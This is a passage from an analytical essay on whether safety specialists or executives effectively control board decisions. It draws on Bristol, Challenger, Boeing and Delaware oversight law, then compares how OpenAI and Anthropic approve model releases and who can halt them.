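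Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the choice to whoever has to act. At the AI company, the staff could report both 0.99% and 1.5% and let the board pick the standard. This preserves much of the division of labour, but the staff would still have to classify the two borderline replies before they could calculate either figure. Heather Douglas described a similar real case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin counted different numbers of tumours.

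A board needs facts even to make value judgments. A limit of 1 failure per 100 attempts may sound strict to directors who imagine a few dozen attempts a year, but it allows 10,000 failures if people make a million attempts. The directors can't decide how much risk to accept until the staff tell them how often people are likely to try.

No board has time to rule on every borderline reply. It is more realistic for staff to make the small judgements, write them down, and bring to the board any that would change the result, such as the 95% standard and the two partial replies. The staff would still choose which judgements to report, so this depends on their honesty unless someone else can repeat the test.

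A board that suspects its staff of designing tests to get the answer they want may make matters worse by becoming a little more sceptical. In Gregor and Michaeli's model of routine and novel projects, mildly sceptical directors turn down some good routine projects and still don't get better evidence on the novel ones.

### Conditions for sound deference

A board has most reason to follow its staff when the two want nearly the same thing. In the spending example without a ceiling, the expected loss from delegation grows with the square of the bias, so the board's expected loss is four times as large when staff want $2 million extra as when they want $1 million extra. The relevant difference is over the decision at hand. The physicists may care as much as the board does about patients' safety but much more than the board does about working with an advanced machine.

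The board also needs a track record it can check. The Federal Reserve's staff make forecasts all year, and anyone can compare them with the official figures later. Safety decisions are harder to check because accidents are rare. If staff have declared 50 machines safe and none has caused an accident, the true accident rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. A board that accepts a rate of at most 1% has learned little from those 50 decisions.

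The third condition is that the board can reverse the decision if its staff turn out to be wrong. The hospital can lease the advanced machine for a year, see how accurate the physicists' forecasts were, and return the machine if too few patients benefit. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although it can't undo harm that users have already done with it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the trained model work, other people will keep copies that the company can't get back.

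Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. A board can take a chance on a new team's advice to sign a lease if it can cancel the lease later, and it can reasonably make a permanent purchase on the advice of people whose forecasts have been right for twenty years. Publishing a model's weights on the basis of 300 test attempts is much harder to justify this way, because the board can't reverse the decision and the safety staff may have had few chances to find out whether their earlier judgements were right. The board would have to rely almost entirely on the staff's good intentions, which don't protect it from an honest mistake in the test.

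## Staff power and executive power told apart

A board can follow its staff's advice only if that advice reaches it. In most organisations, a recommendation passes through at least one executive, who can shorten it, reverse it or withhold it. A poorly informed board may therefore have very powerful specialists, or specialists whom nobody listens to.

Official inquiries and lawsuits can help distinguish staff power from executive power, because they trace a warning from those who first had it to those with the right to decide. They usually follow disasters, so they are better evidence of how knowledge gets lost than of how often this happens.

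### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a teaching hospital in the west of England, performed open-heart surgery on babies. The BRI Inquiry, a public inquiry that reported in 2001, heard from 577 witnesses and obtained the medical records of over 1,800 children. It found that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after this surgery than would be expected at a typical English unit. This figure is a statistical estimate and does not identify particular children. The death rate was probably about double that in the rest of England, and a more difficult mix of patients did not explain the difference.

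The doctors who ran the service recorded operations and deaths, met to discuss the results, and sent yearly returns to a national register, which sent back combined figures for the whole country. By 1990 at the latest, they had data showing that their results were worse than elsewhere. But the 1990 figures happened to be better, which reassured them, and they believed that results would improve as the team gained experience.

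Little of this got any further. The chief executive, John Roylance, ran the hospital trust as a set of almost independent departments and let staff know not to bring him their problems. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to him anyway in 1990, then collected data and showed them to more and more colleagues. The colleagues told him to check his figures and to discuss them with others, including the people whose work worried him. One of the surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the trust's medical director, so a doctor who took a complaint about the surgery to the most senior doctor in management would have taken it to him.

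The board did not see information about how patients fared. Its chairman from 1994, Robert McKinlay, told the inquiry there was no tradition of involving the board or its committees in such matters. He thought the board should be involved, but felt he had to introduce the idea carefully. The surgeons therefore never needed the board's approval to keep operating, and the service did not formally stop until 1995.

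Bristol comes close to staff dominance, since the surgeons' judgement prevailed and nobody above them examined it. But they had that freedom because of how the chief executive ran the trust. Bolsin was a specialist too, and for years his warnings had little effect. The inquiry described a "club culture" that gave too much control to a few people, not to the specialist staff as a whole.

Even a board that knew the death rate might not have acted differently. According to the inquiry, seeing the service as inadequate at the time would have required a different mindset from the one the leading doctors and senior managers shared. A board with the same optimism might have accepted the surgeons' explanation. Still, outside directors who learned that babies were dying at twice the usual rate would very likely have at least asked for a review.

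Better supervision of the surgeons would not have solved every problem either. In 1995, two outside experts, Stuart Hunter and Marc de Leval, reviewed the poor results of one type of operation. The BRI Inquiry quotes their warning that it would be "shortsighted" to blame surgical skill alone. The heart specialists worked in one hospital and the surgeons in another, and there were too few nurses trained to look after children.

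Bristol also had a track record that the board could have checked, which is one of the conditions for sound deference. Heart operations on babies are frequent enough, and deaths were common enough, to compare one hospital with others. The managers deferred without looking at the comparison. Outside the hospital, the national advisory group for specialist services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were checking quality, and the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was doing it.

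### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol made the rockets, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from most of the people involved.

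NASA approved launches in stages. Thiokol certified its rockets to project managers at Marshall, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA's headquarters, was above Aldrich. Like a board, Moore depended on what people below him chose to report, though he was a full-time official.

On the evening of 27 January, the forecast for the launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall in a teleconference that nobody should launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. That flight had also had the worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber hardens and seals a gap more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. He could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on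 a flight at 75°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed Marshall's booster project, objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a flight.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it. When the teleconference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

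The managers had also changed what the engineers needed to prove. Normally Thiokol had to show that its rockets were ready to fly. Lund testified that on this night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and could not. The evidence was too thin to prove either, which would have delayed the launch under the usual rule but let it go ahead under the new one.

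At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, spoke to Aldrich by phone. They discussed the weather in the area where ships would recover the used boosters, but not the O-ring argument that had just ended. Mulloy testified that the matter belonged at his level, that his level had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

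This case offers stronger evidence than most about what would have happened otherwise. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Officials had good reason to say such things after seven deaths, but Hardy had said before the launch that he would not go against a contractor's advice to wait.

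Describing this as a decision by executives leaves out some of what happened. Lund and Hardy held engineering posts, and Hardy testified that the advisers he consulted at Marshall during the break agreed with his reading of the data. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a customer, but Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. If the Commission is right, Thiokol's executives overruled their own specialists partly because an outside organization wanted them to.

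### How an organisation can hide things from its own leaders

The Commission put most of the blame on poor communication and management at Marshall. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, this interpretation has dominated later discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the best-known alternative in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the rules and the organisation's structure were a large part of the problem.

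In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers had seen hot gas damage the O-rings on earlier flights, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time, they studied the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and they came to regard a wider range of damage as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Boisjoly's testimony gives her account some support, since he told the Commission what had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in ordinary conditions. Specialists and executives had agreed about most of the earlier flights, so a study of those flights would not have shown which group had more power.

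Vaughan attributed the ignorance at the top to what she called "structural secrecy". Dividing work among departments and levels leaves each person with only part of the information. Reports get shorter as they go up, and the people who read them know less about the subject than the people who wrote them. Leaders can therefore miss something important even if nobody means to hide it.

If a contractor has 1,000 open problems and each of three levels of managers passes up only the 10% it considers unresolved, one problem reaches the top. This is a sensible way to protect a leader's time if managers correctly judge which problems they have resolved. But if a first-level manager wrongly marks a fatal flaw as resolved, nobody higher up will see it.

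Something similar had happened with the O-rings. After a ring was damaged on a flight in 1985, Marshall put a formal restriction on later launches. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the restriction or the waivers. Marshall's booster project did not class the damage as an "anomaly", which would have generated reports to Aldrich. The readiness papers for Challenger's flight were several inches thick but did not mention the problem.

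Structural secrecy explains those missing reports better than it explains the late telephone call, when Mulloy and Reinartz chose not to raise a subject they had just discussed for more than two hours. But Vaughan's theory would predict the kind of reason Mulloy gave, which was that his level had dealt with it. Executives can keep a warning from their superiors while believing that they are doing their job properly.

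### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, new control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

Stockholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important American company cases, allowed the claim to go ahead. It ruled at the pleading stage, before any trial, when a judge must accept the plaintiffs' specific allegations, draw reasonable inferences in their favour, and decide only whether they would then have a case.

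According to the stockholders, Boeing's employees had raised safety concerns with their managers, but the company had no regular way of passing these to the board. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors set aside no regular time for it. Management reported to them mostly on production and the business. After the first crash, the stockholders alleged, the directors relied on the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem.

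The stockholders had obtained minutes and board papers before suing. If safety did not appear in them, the judge could infer that the board had not discussed it. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported that she concluded most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The directors then agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, so they never answered the allegations at trial.

If the stockholders were right, executives decided what reached Boeing's board and the safety question did not, so the board neither followed its safety specialists nor overruled them. This resembles executive dominance, but the evidence is weaker than in the Challenger case. Boeing engineers designed and approved the software, and the ruling did not establish that executives had rejected a clear recommendation from the specialists to change it, or how the directors would have acted if they had known more.

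### The duty to set up a reporting system

The Boeing suit relied on a legal duty that goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of illegally paying doctors to refer patients, and its stockholders blamed the directors for not preventing this. The judge, William Allen, thought the stockholders would probably have lost, and he approved a settlement that gave them little. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting them the information they need.

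Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by having one and deliberately ignoring what they learn from it.

For years the duty seemed to have little force. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that they had told the directors. The company argued that it had to comply with food safety rules and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court held that this was not enough because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to set up their own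 system for monitoring it.

According to *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, a note on the Boeing ruling by the law firm Sidley, courts then applied the same principles to a drug company's compliance with federal regulations and to a car parts company's financial reporting. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own areas, and must report serious warning signs upwards. If Challenger's managers had been officers of a Delaware company, this duty to report would have fitted their case better than the board's duty of oversight.

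Breach is still very hard to prove. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory" on which to win a case in company law. Stockholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf usually also have to show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue, for instance because at least half of the directors would probably be liable. They need detailed evidence of this before trial.

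A poor system will often satisfy the duty. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into customers' systems. The stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. But the board had assigned the subject to committees, one of which had received a briefing on it, and the stockholders could not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

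The more recent cases have not made the duty much easier to enforce. In September 2025 the court let a claim proceed that directors of Regions, an American bank, had knowingly let unlawful overdraft fees continue. That claim concerned what the directors allegedly did with information they already had. In July 2025, current and former directors of Meta, which owns Facebook, went on trial over their supervision of users' privacy, but they settled on the second day. A Delaware law of March 2025 also means that stockholders can usually demand only a limited set of documents, mainly formal ones such as minutes and board papers. Those may show that a board never discussed safety, but they rarely show what engineers were telling their managers.

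The duty is also a poor test of who holds power. A board that gets a quarterly safety report has probably made the required effort, even if the chief executive writes the report and leaves out what the safety staff most wanted to say.

### Signs that separate staff dominance from executive dominance

A board that wants to know whether specialists or executives control its decisions can look for three signs.

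| What to look at | Points to specialists | Points to executives |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the board directly | Specialists write to it or brief it themselves | The board hears from specialists only through executives |
| Who can dismiss whom | Executives cannot easily remove specialists | Executives can remove specialists without asking the board |
| Whose view prevails when they disagree | The specialists' view | The executives' view |

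Access matters only if people use it. NASA's top managers encouraged staff to report new problems right up to a launch, and on the afternoon before Challenger flew they asked everyone on the management team to call if any arose, but nobody called them about the O-rings. Some specialists can also have more access than others. At Bristol, a surgeon was part of senior management, while an anaesthetist who doubted the surgery wrote to a chief executive who did not want to hear about problems. A board that hears directly from one specialist may therefore not learn what the others think.

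The power to dismiss people can affect what they say even if nobody uses it. The BRI Inquiry said that senior hospital doctors had virtually a job for life, which made it hard for their employers to change how they worked. Specialists with less protection may drop a warning because they expect their manager to resent it. Actual dismissals, such as those of safety staff at OpenAI, are harder to interpret because employer and employee often disagree about the reason. It is more useful to find out whether the executive could have dismissed them without the board's consent.

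A board learns the most about who holds power from cases where staff and executives disagree, but only if it counts those cases separately. Suppose the physicists at the hypothetical hospital make 40 recommendations. The chief executive agrees with 30 and disagrees with 10, and she reverses nine of those 10 before they reach the board. The board then receives what the physicists wanted in 31 of 40 cases, or 78%, which makes them look powerful even though they prevailed in only one of the 10 cases where the chief executive disagreed.

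Even if a chief executive reverses nine in ten staff recommendations, that does not prove executive dominance. She may be turning down expensive equipment that an informed board would also refuse. To find out, the board needs to see the original recommendation and her reasons for changing it, at least for a sample of cases.

A board also needs to know whether the specialists still disagree. One manager signed Thiokol's final recommendation to launch, which did not mention that the company's engineers had advised against launching a few hours earlier. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, saw the recommendation the next morning. He testified that Reinartz had told him some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, but that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed unanimously.

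## Who decides on safety at AI companies, on paper

AI companies have written rules about who approves a new model, as NASA had for launches. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, safety staff test the model, then the chief executive decides, either alone or with one other official, and the board supervises. The companies differ in who chooses the directors and in what the directors can do about a model they think is unsafe.

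### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It focuses on three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

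A release decision under the framework goes through six steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and collects the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. If it is unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts.
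3. For a model that has reached one of these levels, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has picked, decides.
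6. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its main findings and reasons when it releases a major model.

OpenAI describes the members of its Safety Advisory Group as leaders from across the company, so the group is not simply a panel of specialists. The chief executive or a delegate appoints members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and can reappoint members or let their terms run out. The rules on who can remove whom therefore favour the executives. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice.

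The group could still have a lot of real authority. A chief executive with little time to study a Safeguards Report has the same reasons to accept the group's advice as a hospital board has to accept its physicists'. Before it recommends anything, the group also approves the accounts of how a model might cause harm, which the tests depend on, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If it wrongly decides that an update is too minor to be covered, the chief executive and the board's committee may have no report to review.

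OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm, which may narrow the options further. This is sensible advice if two safeguards work equally well and one of them delays a release by six months. But it could also lead the group to drop a delay that an informed board would have wanted, because the group would be anticipating the executives' reaction instead of the board's.

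The framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. For legal purposes, OpenAI has another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Decisions under that document also draw on the safety group's advice, and OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

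### Whether OpenAI's safety committee has the final say

OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. The committee had four members and was chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief it on safety tests for major releases, and it would talk regularly with safety staff. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

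In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms that OpenAI and the state agreed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the memorandum authorises OpenAI's safety committee, which now belongs to the nonprofit, to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett likewise describes a right to control safety procedures and halt releases.

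Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides whether to release each model and does not need the committee's consent first. This is compatible with the committee's right to stop a release, because his decision stands unless the committee objects and overrides him.

The committee has the right to halt a model that meets the thresholds, so it can overrule the staff's judgements about risk. In the earlier example of a safety test, it could insist on 99% confidence even if the staff had chosen 95%. But it would have to know that the staff had made a choice, and executives briefing it might mention only that the model had passed.

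The two documents also differ in how easily OpenAI can change them. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive then decides, as in the usual process. The memorandum is an agreement with the state's Attorney General, so OpenAI presumably can't rewrite it alone. If a future version of the framework left out the board's right to reverse decisions, the committee could still rely on the memorandum.

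Delaware, where the company is incorporated, also required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Stokel-Walker reports that Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Many of the other directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

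The agreements with the two states are meant to limit that temptation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. Directors therefore can't use stockholders' interests to justify approving a risky model, but those who want to approve it can often find another reason. A director could sincerely argue that a quick release will help doctors, or that a more careless rival will otherwise release a similar model first.

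### How Anthropic approves a release

Anthropic assesses its most serious risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and last revised in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its systems, the protections against them, and whether it should keep developing and releasing models in light of the risks. The board and an independent trust receive the reports, and outside parties can review them.

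Much of the public information about who decides on safety comes from the documents Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the Frontier Red Team, a group of specialist staff, studies each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict who has access, or keep the model from general use.

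Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The officer may have a scientist's training, but the power to approve plans comes with the post, so the officer belongs with the executives for the question of who controls the decision. If both must agree, the officer can block a plan the chief executive wants, but the strength of that safeguard depends on whether the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses.

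The board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. The committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, so they are likely to depend more on the company's staff for technical judgement than Kolter does at OpenAI.

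A company can argue that releasing a somewhat dangerous model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on this argument, the executives' judgement is not enough, and both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. OpenAI allows itself a similar argument if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards, but it must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce what it is doing, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Its framework does not list board approval among these conditions.

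Anthropic's rule gives the board and the trust authority over cases that rely "heavily" on other companies' risks, which is the argument executives under competitive pressure are most likely to make. But someone has to decide whether a case meets that description. Suppose a Risk Report gives four reasons for releasing a model, one of which is a comparison with a rival. If the executives call it a minor reason, they can proceed on their own authority. Whoever makes that judgement controls whether the question reaches the board for a vote. Sharma raises the related problem of who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it goes ahead.

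The two companies' procedures compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company's testers, with outside experts for some deeper studies | The Frontier Red Team for cyberattacks, and other teams and outside testers for other dangers |
| What the assessment consists of | A Capabilities Report and, for dangerous models, a Safeguards Report | Risk Reports, and an assessment before each release |
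| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Specialist staff, through their assessments |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who is told | The Safety and Security Committee | The board and the trust |
| Who else must approve | Nobody | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on other companies' risks |
| Who can stop it | The Safety and Security Committee, or the board | The board, through its general authority over the company |

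The last entry for Anthropic is less definite than OpenAI's. A company's directors can overrule its executives, so Anthropic's board could vote to hold back a model. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied the prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on such questions.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Unusually, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's preliminary *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes five classes of shares.

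| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors | One vote a share |
| N | Business partners | Generally none |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |

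The board has seven seats. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the directors, and that the founders' votes decide the other three seats. Sharma notes that one of the trust's seats has extra approval requirements. If the trust could not get that approval, it would choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

The final prospectus of November keeps the same division between the trust and the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Inside that company, each founder has one vote and a majority normally decides, so four founders who agree can direct the whole 50.1%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do so alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

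The founders can also vote their own ordinary shares in addition to the 50.1%, though they don't have to cast these votes the same way. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 246 million Class A shares for each founder at the end of September 2026, or about 1.7 billion in all, including certain stock options.

The trust would keep its majority even if the founders' involvement ended. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then choose the other directors. According to KSL, directors would from that point serve staggered three-year terms, so outside investors could not replace all of their directors in a single year.

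Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, exempts the company from some of its usual rules because the trust controls most of the board seats. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee. She also chairs the board. Executives therefore take part in choosing directors and running the board, even though an independent trust elects the majority.

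### Choosing directors and stopping a model

Press accounts of these arrangements often focus on who controls the company, usually meaning who can elect its directors. Being able to elect directors doesn't necessarily give someone the power to decide what happens to a particular model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic's trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Libnanews adds that the trust doesn't run the company from day to day or set strategy in place of the board.

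Suppose the trustees hear on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they believe it is unsafe. They can't order anyone to stop the release unless it needs their approval under the rule about other companies' risks. They can ask the directors they elected to call a board meeting and vote against the release. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can outvote the founders' three by four to three. The new directors would have to learn about the model from the executives they were about to overrule, and all of this would have to happen by Friday.

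The right to choose directors has more effect over years than over days. Trustees who want a cautious company can elect cautious directors, and executives who know this may drop a risky plan before anyone objects. The trust would then influence releases without replacing a director. Such anticipation would be as hard to prove here as in the school districts.

OpenAI's nonprofit has both kinds of right. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its committee can halt a model directly. In the Monday example, Kolter's committee could stop the release without first replacing directors. So on paper, OpenAI's overseers have the more useful power in an emergency.

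Anthropic's trustees have fewer reasons to want a release than the OpenAI Foundation's directors do, because neither the trustees nor their trust would profit from it. The foundation owned 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring. If a delay cut the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it might have spent on charitable work. Its directors would not lose money personally, but they might see the foundation's loss as a respectable reason to let the release go ahead.

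Rights on paper also depend on who can enforce them. Outside shareholders can sue over a suspected breach of Anthropic's trust agreement only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep holding them until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, few investors could afford such a stake. The trustees who vote, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement separately, so in practice it protects the public mainly if one of those three chooses to enforce it.

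None of the other large developers has a body like the trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the directors with formal authority over its models also supervise Google's search and advertising businesses. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the votes, so he can decide whether a director who votes to stop a release stays on the board. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Such companies can still write careful rules, and OpenAI credits Meta's published framework with helping it choose which dangers to track.

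### What happens if the overseers do nothing

The fallback outcome matters slightly differently for AI releases than for school budgets, because the people who supervise the decision often don't vote on it. When they don't, the outcome depends on which rule applies.

| Situation | Outcome if the overseers do nothing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive has approved a model | The release goes ahead |
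| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a plan on ordinary grounds | The plan goes ahead |
| Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks of other companies' models | The plan has to wait for the board and the trust |
| An OpenAI model has reached the Critical level, and the company has not yet specified safeguards for that level | Development has to stop until it does |

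In the last case, the framework protects the public even if the board does nothing. However, the executives can end the halt without the board's consent by specifying the safeguards. The board would again have to step in if it thought the new safeguards were too weak.

The difference between a right to object and a duty to approve is clearest when a committee is split. For example, a four-member committee might need three votes to act, with two members who think a model is safe and two who think it is dangerous. Neither side has three votes, so the model is held back if its release requires the committee's approval, but released if the committee can only halt releases. The same happens if two members are in favour, one is against and one is undecided or absent.

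A committee that has to approve each release can also refuse to vote until it has seen the original test results and spoken to the people who ran the tests. A committee that can only halt releases can ask for the same things, and OpenAI's committee is entitled to demand reports. But if the answers arrive after the release date, the committee has to choose between stopping a model it doesn't yet understand and letting the release go ahead. Anthropic's regular reports don't solve this problem, since they come every three to six months and may not coincide with a release.

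Requiring approval also has drawbacks. It delays safe models whenever the committee is slow, and for incremental updates the delay may not be worth it. It also adds little if the committee approves releases by default. Suppose an informed committee would stop 10 of a company's next 100 releases, but hears of the problem in time for only six of them. With a right to halt releases, it can stop at most those six. If it had to approve every release but approved any it had heard no complaints about, it would also stop six. To stop any of the other four, it would have to withhold approval until it saw evidence that the model was safe.

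Commercial promises can make either rule harder to use. Sharma describes a company that has promised customers a delivery date and reserved computing capacity, so a delay would make it miss its quarterly revenue target. He suggests that before approving a launch, boards should have the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the directors can't realistically use their right to stop the release.

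## What has happened between safety staff and boards at AI companies

The case for thinking that safety staff dominate the boards of AI companies runs as follows:

1. Directors cannot check the evidence about a model's safety themselves.
2. Safety staff produce that evidence.
3. Boards approve the proposals that reach them.
4. So decisions follow the safety staff's preference, even where an informed board would have chosen differently.

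Even if the first three statements are all true, the conclusion could still be false. Executives stand between the safety staff and the board, and they may be the ones getting their way. The whole workforce, most of whom do not work on safety, may have forced a decision by threatening to leave. Or the board may have made the decision itself. An event helps to distinguish these explanations only if the groups involved disagreed, and at OpenAI they have disagreed sharply several times.

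### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) worked for the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

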